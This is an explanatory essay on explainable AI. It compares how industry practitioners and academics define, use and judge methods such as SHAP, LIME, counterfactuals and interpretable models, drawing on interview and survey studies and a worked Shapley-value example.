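# Industry and academic views on applied explainable AI: where they agree and where they differ

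## What is explainable AI, and who counts as industry and as academia?

Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods and research that aim to help people understand why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. The model's rules come from a training procedure that developers run on past examples, so nobody writes them by hand. When a bank uses such a model to decide on loans, the applicant, the loan officer, the engineer who has to repair the model and the auditor may all want the reason for a particular decision. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) call these people stakeholders and use "explainability" loosely, for any technique that helps a user or developer see why a model does what it does.

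Many writers use "interpretability" to mean the same thing as "explainability", but others distinguish the two. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual distinction, in which a model is interpretable if a person can follow its workings directly, while explainability applies when the model is too complex for that and a second method has to explain it.

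Universities and companies both work on explainable AI methods, but they do not always want the same thing from them. People have been studying for some years whether the research gives companies what they need when they put a model to use, though most of the evidence comes from small samples.

### Models people can read and models they cannot

A lender's model might be a short decision tree: refuse if debts exceed half of income, refuse if the applicant has recently missed a payment, otherwise approve. Anybody can read these rules and argue with them. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that an interpretable model is usually one whose form its designers have constrained, for example by keeping it short or by requiring that the chance of approval never fall as income rises.

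A neural network can't be read this way. It passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, with millions of learned numbers or more, and no single number means anything to a loan officer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that even developers, who design the training process, in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Models that add up the votes of hundreds of decision trees have a similar problem, since a person may be able to follow each tree but not the combined result.

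Rudin also calls a model a "black box" if its owner keeps it secret. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. Such secrecy is a business decision, and she thinks only policy can overcome it.

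If people cannot read a model, they can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it.

Researchers disagree about whether simple models can match the accuracy of complex ones. Lundberg and Lee assume that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns such as age or income. She says that on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained far more by interpreting the results and repairing the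 data. Her evidence comes largely from tabular problems, and she grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. Lenders have to take her argument seriously because loan data are tabular, but it has less force for large language models. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but concede that language models have no known interpretable design and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

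The label "inherently interpretable" may also be misleading. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common claim that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable. If a model has hundreds or thousands of weights, no reader could say why a given applicant failed.

### The main kinds of post-hoc explanation

An applicant has asked for a loan and the lender's model has refused. What could the lender show?

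**Feature attribution** gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a single output. Low income might count 0.20 against the applicant, and a long stay at the same address 0.05 in favour. SHAP and LIME, the two best-known explanation methods, both do this by changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes.

A **counterfactual explanation** states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The lender can find this out by running the model on altered applications, without explaining the model's internals. Usually several different changes would have altered the output, and the smallest may be of little use to the applicant, such as being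 younger, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set.

**Concept-based explanation** describes a model's decision in terms people use, such as "seasonal worker", even if the model has no input column for them. The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) starts with a set of examples of the concept and a set of random examples. A simple classifier learns to tell the two sets apart by the activity they cause inside the network, which yields a direction in that activity. For each refused applicant, the analyst then tests whether a small step in the "seasonal worker" direction would make refusal more likely, and reports the share for whom it would. Because even a random set of examples yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent across runs.

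With **data attribution**, the lender would name the past loans in the training data that most influenced this refusal. Finding them exactly would mean deleting one past loan, retraining the model, seeing what changes, and repeating this for every loan, which is too slow to be practical. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use the model's derivatives to estimate the effect of each deletion without retraining.

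**Mechanistic interpretability** tries to identify the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. Researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. In the lender's network, they might look for parts that jointly work out a ratio of debt to income, though they may not find anything so familiar. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that had learned to add numbers in clock arithmetic. It used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, instead of the simple carries a person would use, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

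The step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, known as chain of thought, may also count as an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues list it among the post-hoc methods but do not claim that it is accurate.

Some of these explanations are local, meaning they concern a single decision, as the £45,000 figure does. Others are global and describe the model's behaviour in general. The score for "seasonal worker" is global because it covers all refused applicants.

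### A Shapley value worked by hand

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output.

For a different applicant, the model's average probability of approval is 0.30 with no features known, 0.50 with only income known, 0.40 with only debt known, and 0.90 with both known. Together, the two features raise the probability by 0.60. Income's share of that increase depends on which feature comes first, so the Shapley value averages over both orders.

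| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.35 and debt 0.25, and the two sum to the 0.60 rise. For n features the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, this is the only one with three properties they consider desirable, one being that the contributions add up to the output. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates the values.

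The 0.35 describes only the lender's model. The model can rely on income even if a rise in income doesn't cause people to repay. SHAP's own documentation includes a warning about this, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg.

The Shapley value also doesn't tell applicants what to change. Income adds 0.20 in one order and 0.50 in the other, so no single change to the application corresponds to the average, 0.35. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give a stronger example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Their model's score rises with its one input up to a peak and then falls. A person whose input is exactly at the peak gets a large positive Shapley value and may conclude that increasing the input would help, but any increase would lower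 the score.

Fairness is even harder to assess. Suppose the lender's file records the same debt twice, once in pounds and once in dollars. The model's behaviour and the four probabilities stay the same, but the credit is now split among three features. Income's value rises from 0.35 to 0.40 and each debt entry gets 0.10, so the total for debt falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Kumar and colleagues show why this matters for audits. If one of the duplicate features is a protected characteristic and the other is a seemingly neutral column that tracks it perfectly, two auditors who disagree about which columns to count will report different figures for the same model. They also cite researchers who built models that discriminate on realistic applications but not on the artificial ones that a common version of SHAP feeds in, so the attributions don't reveal the discrimination. Even if everyone agreed on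 the 0.35 figure, it wouldn't settle whether the lender should give income that much weight.

### LIME, faithfulness and simplicity

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a year before SHAP. To explain one decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs the lender's model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a short linear model to the results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the lender's model, π is the weighting by closeness, L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's under that weighting, and Ω measures the complexity of g, for instance by the number of inputs it uses. The explanation holds only for applications close to the original.

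Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners and academics for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* and found two main requirements for a useful explanation, which correspond to the two terms in LIME's formula. One is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model did. The other is simplicity, which in practice often means few inputs. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Simplicity tends to reduce faithfulness because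 a shorter explanation leaves more out.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) should be kept separate from plausibility (how convincing the explanation looks to people). An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin thinks this happened when ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

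No post-hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model, since it would then be identical to the model. Rudin concludes that people should not rely on such explanations for high-stakes decisions, because if an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong and nobody knows which ones. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness is impossible, but they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input, so that users can decide whether that is enough. They would apply the same tests to Rudin's interpretable models.

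### Who belongs to which group

"Academia" in this field includes machine-learning researchers, human-computer interaction researchers, and scholars of law and ethics. Machine-learning researchers invent methods and present them at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Human-computer interaction researchers study the people who receive explanations, often through user studies that measure participants' understanding, opinion or performance after they are given explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that such studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues than at machine-learning ones. Wachter and colleagues observed in 2017 that machine-learning researchers mostly wanted explanations for debugging and for other programmers, whereas law and ethics scholars wanted to know whether a decision was lawful and who was liable for it. A claim about what academics think may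 therefore apply to only some of these groups.

Industry is also varied. A bank that deploys a model needs its own risk department to approve it, while a vendor of explanation tools has to persuade the bank that it needs them. An industrial research lab, such as Microsoft Research or Google DeepMind, publishes papers like a university department, but its parent company may build products on the results. These interests can bias the evidence. Fiddler Labs, a vendor, led around twenty of the interviews that Bhatt and colleagues report, all with people on teams that did not yet use explanation tools. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether explainability would help with their problems. A yes from a prospective customer is only weak evidence that it would.

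People also move between industry and academia, or work in both. Lundberg published SHAP while at the University of Washington and later co-wrote the warning in its documentation while at Microsoft. The 2026 paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues has ten authors, including staff of Google, Amazon, eBay, Bosch and Microsoft and academics at Harvard, Duke and Rutgers. Sharkey's co-authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-up Goodfire, from several universities, and from organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR AI that are neither universities nor ordinary companies.

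Even careful studies can be inconsistent about who counts as industry and who counts as academia. Dhaini and colleagues list ten industry interviewees and five academics in their table of participants, but refer to nine practitioners and six people from research institutions when they discuss the study's limits. The difference may be a data scientist at a start-up's research lab, whom the table puts in industry. In their second set of interviews, on how organisations use explanations, Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly thirty people. About a third came from non-profits and universities, including some professors who described their consulting work.

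### What interviews, surveys and paper counts can show

In an interview, a data scientist can explain why a team dropped a method, which download statistics would not show. Interviews are less suited to measuring how common such decisions are. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to take part, and a referral brought the total to 15. Each person therefore accounts for almost seven percentage points, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about explainability probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from their percentages. Interviewees also report only what they believe they do. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

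Everyone in a survey answers the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare, but a survey still has most of these problems. Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had 34 respondents, and they acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. They also pooled researchers with practitioners, so the totals alone cannot show whether the two groups differ.

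Counting papers avoids self-selection and gives much larger samples. Moshkovitz and colleagues gathered 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 fixed questions about each. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a check, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so differences of a few percentage points between categories mean little, but a gap as large as 10% versus 75% would remain even if many answers were wrong. The count covers what researchers claim in their papers, not whether anyone outside the conference used their methods. It also excludes human-computer interaction venues, which publish much of the academic work that presents explanations to people.

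## What do researchers and practitioners say when asked the same questions?

A direct comparison of industry and academia requires asking people from both the same questions, which two recent studies have tried. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and five from universities, and Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people, most of them academics. Both teams mostly pooled the two groups' answers, but readers can work out some of the differences from their tables.

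### Fifteen interviews about language processing

Dhaini and colleagues asked about systems that process text, such as classifiers that detect hate speech or software that matches CVs to jobs. They held the interviews over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024, with two researchers in every session. They looked for candidates among earlier contacts, through referrals and on LinkedIn, and considered only people with experience in both language processing and explainability. The interviewees received the questions beforehand, and the interviewers kept to them apart from small changes in order or wording.

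Both groups average 4.4 years of experience in language processing. Seven of the ten industry interviewees are data scientists, two are machine-learning engineers, and one is a "model steward" at a financial company. The study therefore compares people who build or look after models with people who research them, and it can't show what others in a company think, such as lawyers, product managers or loan officers.

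The research focused mainly on industry from the start. In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating the Status Quo of Explainable NLP in Practice*, co-author Rabets set out to interview practitioners and developers. In the later paper, Dhaini and colleagues treat the academics' answers as supplementary and draw mainly on the industry interviews for their list of barriers and remedies. They come from both academia and industry themselves, with three working at the Technical University of Munich and one at the software company SAP.

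Dhaini and colleagues analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers group answers into themes and accept that their own judgement shapes the grouping. They say that another team might not arrive at the same themes. The interviewees agreed only to anonymous publication, so the full transcripts are not public. Readers can check a conclusion against the rest of the paper when Dhaini and colleagues give a count or identify which interviewee they mean, but have to take their general impressions on trust.

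### Two words with several meanings

Early in each interview, the researchers asked what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean and whether they differ. Seven of the 15 interviewees said the words are interchangeable. Ten described explainability as giving the reasons for a model's output, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model's internals, such as how training updates its weights. Some who treated the words as interchangeable still considered explainability the broader term.

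According to Dhaini and colleagues, the practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than the researchers. This is one of their few direct comparisons, but they give no counts for it. The difference is plausible, since most of the practitioners have the same job, whereas the academics work with a contradictory literature.

*Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) compares published definitions, including two of interpretability that differ. Miller, taking a psychological view, defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Rudin reserves the word for models that people can read without help. If a lender attaches a clear SHAP chart to a neural network's refusal of a loan, the chart can make the decision more interpretable under Miller's definition, but not under Rudin's, because nothing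 added after training can make the network itself interpretable.

Writers also disagree about whether interpretability or explainability is the broader term. Some of those in the 2022 comparison treat interpretability as broader, with explainability supporting it. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, quotes a paper with the opposite view, in which explainability covers every action taken to explain. The survey also proposes its own distinction, in which explanation methods produce "insights", explainability aims to meet an audience's need with them, and interpretability concerns whether they fit what the audience already knows. Its authors admit that this distinction is not ideal.

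For companies, the most awkward conflict is with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose voluntary guidance many organisations consult. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risk, explainability refers to the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability to the meaning of its output. That is roughly the reverse of what ten of the 15 interviewees said. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, makes the same distinction as NIST, using interpretability for why a model produced an output and explainability for how it works internally. But a few lines earlier, the review cites researchers who describe explainability as what tells people why a model made its decisions.

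Suppose the lender buys its model from a vendor under a contract that requires the model to be "interpretable". Most of the interviewees would expect the vendor to reveal the model's internals. A vendor who follows NIST could reasonably supply a description of why the model refused each applicant, and both sides would believe they had kept to the contract.

Researchers disagree about whether better definitions would help. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in the manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, report that some of their colleagues consider the search for definitions futile or even counterproductive, while others keep proposing new ones. They themselves think the ambiguity can hold back the development of useful systems, and they want any new definition to start from how people already use the words. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a more recent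 review, finds no consensus on exact technical definitions but describes the rough idea as undisputed, and it uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. In contrast, NIST (2021) argued from experimental psychology, including work on how people interpret numbers, that the two are distinct requirements for a machine-learning system.

In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) at Cardiff University and IBM argue that a reason for the confusion is that several communities use the same words for overlapping but not identical concerns. This fits the practitioners in Dhaini and colleagues' study, who mostly share a profession and a vocabulary. It fits the five academics less well, since they also share a profession but, according to Dhaini and colleagues, varied more.

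*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Because the definition refers to a given audience, the same model can be explainable to an engineer but not to a borrower. The document is meant to help organisations comply with regulations whichever term the regulations use.

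Most interviewees wanted common definitions. A data scientist at a delivery company said common definitions help when a team builds tools for consumers or tools that can affect people's lives. That seems right, because an engineer looking for a bug loses little if a colleague uses a different term, but someone who has to write or meet a requirement needs to know what it means.

### What the interviewees wanted explanations for

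When asked about goals, interviewees most often mentioned justifying a model's output to someone else. Some said that clients such as doctors and patients fear models whose outputs come without reasons. A data scientist at an AI consultancy saw explanations as a way to reassure these clients and remove an obstacle to adoption.

Dhaini and colleagues sort the answers by an existing scheme with four purposes: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. They find justification in the answers of nine of the ten industry interviewees and four of the five academics, and conclude that the two groups have the same motives. But "justify" covers user trust, legal compliance and one academic's wish to make it easier to write rules for content moderation. The result changes if one counts the specific goals listed for each interviewee and separates them by employer.

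| Goal listed for the interviewee | Industry (10) | Academia (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, acceptance or confidence | 4 | 3 |
| Understanding the model or its predictions | 7 | 0 |
| Debugging or improving the model | 5 | 0 |
| Compliance with regulations | 1 | 0 |
| Accountability, or writing policies and rules | 0 | 2 |

Some people appear in more than one row. The row on understanding probably exaggerates the difference, because two academics mentioned transparency, which could mean much the same thing. Five industry interviewees and no academics wanted to debug or improve a model, and debugging is harder to confuse with another goal.

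This difference is natural to expect, because a company that has put a model to work has to repair it when it fails, while an academic can often publish a paper about a model that nobody relies on. But the evidence is weak. Five of the 15 people mentioned debugging, and all five came from industry. If employer made no difference, that would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The result also depends on how one classifies people. One of the five is a data scientist at a start-up's research lab, who could belong to either group. Moving this person to the research group makes the counts four of nine in industry and one of six in research.

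The paper's text doesn't fully match its table, either. In the text, Dhaini and colleagues describe debugging as a common goal and cite three more industry interviewees, two who worked on machine translation and one on legal applications. The table lists all three under justification, not debugging. If the text is correct, the industry count for debugging rises to eight of ten while the academic count stays at zero, which sharpens the contrast. However, one academic did bring up debugging elsewhere in the interview, saying that a useful explanation would point out the data samples that influence wrong decisions.

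Dhaini and colleagues also write that both groups regard explainability as essential for building trust and meeting regulatory requirements. The table lists trust for both groups, but only one person, a data scientist at a software company, gave compliance as a goal.

### Requirements, methods and satisfaction

Explainability had been a main requirement in the projects of seven of the 15 interviewees. For five it was an additional feature, and for three it was neither. Dhaini and colleagues identify four of the seven, all from industry, who had worked in finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs. The person who described the medical project said that the users wanted to see which features the model used to make decisions. That person now works for an order and delivery platform, so people evidently drew on earlier jobs as well as current ones, which makes "industry" and "academia" even rougher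 labels for their experience.

The answers about methods were more uniform. Eight people had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six a gradient-based method, which uses the model's derivatives to estimate how much each word affects the output. Three had also tried other methods, such as decision trees for classifying text. Dhaini and colleagues write that all 15 had used methods from the family that includes SHAP and LIME, and that everybody had used SHAP, LIME or both. These figures can all be correct only if nobody used both, because eight and seven add up to 15. If anyone did use both, someone else must have used neither. That person may have used another method from the same family, or one of the counts may be wrong.

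Even allowing for a small error, SHAP and LIME were clearly the standard tools on both sides. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the projects involved classification, in which the model assigns a text to a category, and SHAP and LIME suit such tasks well. They are much less practical for large language models because of the computing power and memory they would need. The last interview took place in September 2024, so the popularity of these methods in the sample is little evidence of what teams that have since moved to such models use.

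Eleven of the 15 interviewees said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals, and four said they were. The paper does not break this result down by group. Because five interviewees were academics and ten worked in industry, the 11 who were dissatisfied must have included at least six from industry, and could have included all ten. The number of dissatisfied academics could be anywhere from one to five, so it is unknown whether the industry interviewees were more critical than the academics.

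### A survey with few people from companies

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people about a recent project in which they had used an explainability method. Of the 43 respondents, nine had used only inherently interpretable models. The main results cover the other 34, who had used at least one post-hoc method.

Of these 34 people, 24 (70.6%) worked in academia, six (17.6%) in industry, two at research institutes and one at a standards organisation. One gave no affiliation. Moshkovitz and colleagues call the whole group "practitioners" in several places, by which they seem to mean anyone who applies explanation methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning: A Practitioner's Perspective* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) also uses the word to include academics. In that study, participants saw pairs of explanations that different methods had produced for the same prediction.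 Of the 25 participants, 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 worked at three companies.

The survey provides only weak evidence about companies because six of its 34 respondents worked in industry. Even the most common answer, which 24 people gave, could have come entirely from the 28 respondents outside industry.

The table shows some of the main answers as numbers of people, worked out from the published percentages. Respondents could choose several answers to a question.

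| Answer | Users of post-hoc methods (34) | Users of interpretable models only (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: understand patterns in data | 20 | 8 |
| Goal: enhance trust | 20 | 7 |
| Goal: debug or improve the model | 18 | 5 |
| Goal: comply with regulations | 3 | 1 |
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 5 |
| Chose it because it was popular | 16 | 4 |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 10 | 6 |
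| Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 15 | 3 |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 15 | 3 |
| Said the method helped significantly | 15 | 7 |

The explanations were most often for machine-learning researchers and practitioners (21 of the 34 projects), followed by experts in other fields (17) and non-experts (10). Feature attribution was the most popular type of method, used by 24 people, followed by concept-based explanations (10), counterfactuals (9), explanations based on language models (8), mechanistic interpretability (4) and data attribution (3).

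There was much less agreement within feature attribution, where 24 users named 16 different techniques. Across all classes, respondents named 40. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that different tasks may justify some of this variety. Still, eight people said they had not known which method to choose, and nine said they had not known how to set its parameters. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to pick a popular, well-documented method, as about half of the respondents did. Other users may already have found the bugs in a popular method, but its popularity doesn't ensure that it describes the model correctly.

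The respondents were also inconsistent in how they checked their explanations. Fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks suited to the problem, 12 used a quantitative metric and four conducted a user study. Eight did no checking. Of these, five expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their own expectations, and three were not sure.

The most common check, comparing an explanation with expert knowledge, shows whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose the lender's model has learned to refuse people because of a clerical code that happens to track missed payments. A credit expert would find a faithful explanation odd because it would name the code, but would accept an unfaithful one that named debt and income. This check is useful for finding faults in a model once people trust the explanation, but it can't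 justify that trust.

Respondents also reported practical problems. Thirteen had trouble fitting the method into their existing workflow, ten lacked the computing resources or data it needed, and four could not find an easy off-the-shelf implementation.

Even so, 15 of the 34 said the method had helped significantly with their goals, and 11 said it had helped moderately. Only one said it had not helped at all. But satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and the question measures only whether people felt helped. Someone who never checked an explanation could feel helped by a wrong one.

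### The nine who used only interpretable models

The nine respondents who used no post-hoc methods were the most satisfied. Seven said their models had helped significantly, and two said moderately. Six of the nine had chosen their method because rigorous research supported it, compared with ten of the 34 other respondents. None of the nine used a quantitative metric to check correctness. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this fits the nature of such models, which need no separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

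This is only weak support for Rudin, one of the survey's authors, because the group had just nine people. If the two groups were equally likely to report significant help, a result at least this favourable to interpretable models would occur about 8% of the time. The nine were also more experienced, with four having worked in machine learning for over nine years, and their problems may have been better suited to simple models. A team that tried an interpretable model, found it too inaccurate and switched to a neural network would not be in this group.

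Interpretable models did not remove every difficulty either. Three of the nine did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and three found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. A loan officer, for example, may not understand why a short list of rules makes sense, even if the rules describe the model exactly.

### Two older comparisons

Neither of the recent studies tested whether researchers and practitioners respond differently to the same explanation. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019), an earlier experiment, comes closer. It used sales data from the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize, whose analysts were considering more complex forecasting models. Analysts and their managers were reluctant to adopt models they could not understand, especially when a forecast turned out badly wrong.

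The researchers designed an explanation for such errors. Their method takes the inputs that mattered most to the forecast, tests many altered values, and keeps those that would have led to a reasonable forecast. The user then sees each input's actual value beside its reasonable range. In one example, a store's floor surface was 2,013.6, while the range was 972 to 1,725. The explanation also gives the direction of the effect, for example that sales increase with floor surface.

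Seventy-five people took part, including a control group that did not receive these explanations. Lucic's later thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), reports the answers of practitioners and researchers separately. In both groups, people who saw the explanations reported a better understanding of why the model made large errors. The explanations did not significantly change either group's trust in the model, confidence in its performance or willingness to deploy it.

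Lucic notes that the effect on understanding was stronger for researchers, with a chi-squared statistic of 14.2 against 6.94 for practitioners. The statistic measures how far the answers of people with and without explanations differ from what chance would produce. Comparing the two values does not test whether researchers benefited more, and a modest difference in group size could account for part of the gap. The safer reading is that both groups reacted in the same way, feeling they understood the errors better but being no more willing to use the model.

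KDnuggets' *How Important is that Machine Learning Model be Understandable?* (2018) has far more respondents but covers much less. It polled over 500 readers of the data-science website on how often it had been important that their models be understandable to humans. About 37% answered "always" and 48% "frequently". Academics were the most likely group to answer "always", while people who worked for a company or for themselves were the most likely to answer "frequently" (51.6%). This may be because companies have many models, such as those that sort internal documents, whose workings nobody needs to know. But only 9% of the voters, around 45 people, were academics, and all the voters had chosen to click on a poll about understandable models.

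### What the interviews and the survey support together

Of the two recent studies, Dhaini and colleagues' has a tiny sample with more people from industry than from academia, while Moshkovitz and colleagues' has a larger sample with few people from industry. Because their weaknesses differ, a finding is more credible if it appears in both.

The best-supported point of agreement is the reliance on feature attribution. In the interviews, it was the standard approach in both companies and universities. In the survey, 24 of the 34 users of post-hoc methods had used it. Only ten of the 34 were not known to be academics, so at least 14 of the 24 known academics had used it. Academics who apply explanations to a problem therefore tend to choose the same kind of method as people in companies, whatever new methods other academics are developing.

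Both groups also want explanations to increase trust. Three academics and four industry interviewees gave this as a goal, and so did at least ten of the academics in the survey. Only one of the 15 interviewees and three of the 34 survey respondents mentioned regulation. Hardly anyone in these samples had a job that involves answering to a regulator, so the low counts don't show that regulation is unimportant to, for example, a bank's legal department.

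Of the 15 interviewees, 11 called their methods insufficient, while 26 of the 34 survey respondents said theirs had helped at least moderately. These answers are compatible because the questions were different, and a method can be useful without being sufficient. For example, a data scientist may use SHAP to find a faulty column in the data and still be unable to tell a customer why the model refused a claim. People in both studies also reported difficulty judging whether an explanation is any good, which fits this interpretation.

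The contrast over debugging is weaker, and the two studies give no good reason to think that academics don't care about it. No academic in the interviews gave it as a goal, but 18 of the 34 survey respondents did, and at least eight of those were academics. The format may explain some of the discrepancy, since the survey listed debugging as an option, while the interviewees had to think of it themselves. Debugging may come to mind sooner for people who have to keep a model running.

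## Who receives explanations in companies, and for what?

In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues concluded that most explanations went to the engineers who built and repaired the models. They interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations, across two sets of interviews, for what they believed was the first study of how organisations use explanation methods in deployed systems.

In the first set of interviews, a vendor spoke to about 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams used no explanation tools, so the benefits they described were ones they hoped for. Most struggled with debugging, because they could not tell why a model did badly on certain inputs or which features they could drop. One had 60 features and suspected that five might work equally well. For monitoring, several wanted an alert when incoming data drifted away from the training data, and a way to see whether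 the model relied on the drifting features. Teams whose models affected customers wanted transparency, for example to answer complaints. In financial organisations, where internal risk and legal teams audit every model, data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound. One test of soundness is whether a small change in the input causes an unexpectedly large change in the output, which can mean that the model is unstable.

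The second set, of about 30 people, concerned explanations that organisations had put to use. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples.

| Field | What the model does | Type of explanation | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predicts loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Assesses risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Flags malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
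| Finance | Helps distribute cash | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Detects smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Judges the sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | Checks access to Medicare | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Detects objects in images | Smallest alteration that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

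Engineers receive the explanation in five of the eight cases, and specialists who work with the model's output receive it in the other three. The person affected by the decision does not receive it in any of them. The eight cases are a selection, so they don't show how common this is across industry, but Bhatt and colleagues report the same pattern across the whole second set.

Engineers found explanations useful for improving models, as in the case of a company that analyses video of drivers. The company had one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that the cheek model was also using the mouth, because people who smile usually raise their cheeks too. An engineer who learns this can change the model or the training data, but a driver could do nothing with the information.

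Organisations had another reason to keep explanations internal. They judged explanations against the views of experts in the field, and the two often differed. Engineers could investigate the difference, but a customer might conclude that the company's decision made no sense.

The choice of interviewees may have exaggerated the role of engineers. About half of the people in the second set were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors. Around half of the organisations were academic or non-profit, and most belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where some of the paper's authors worked. People in these jobs know more about how engineers use explanations than about how customer-service staff use them.

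### From collecting data to monitoring the model

Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) set out to extend Bhatt's results beyond debugging to the other parts of the work on a model, mainly in manufacturing. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, they held 36 interviews and compared the answers with published research on each stage of a project.

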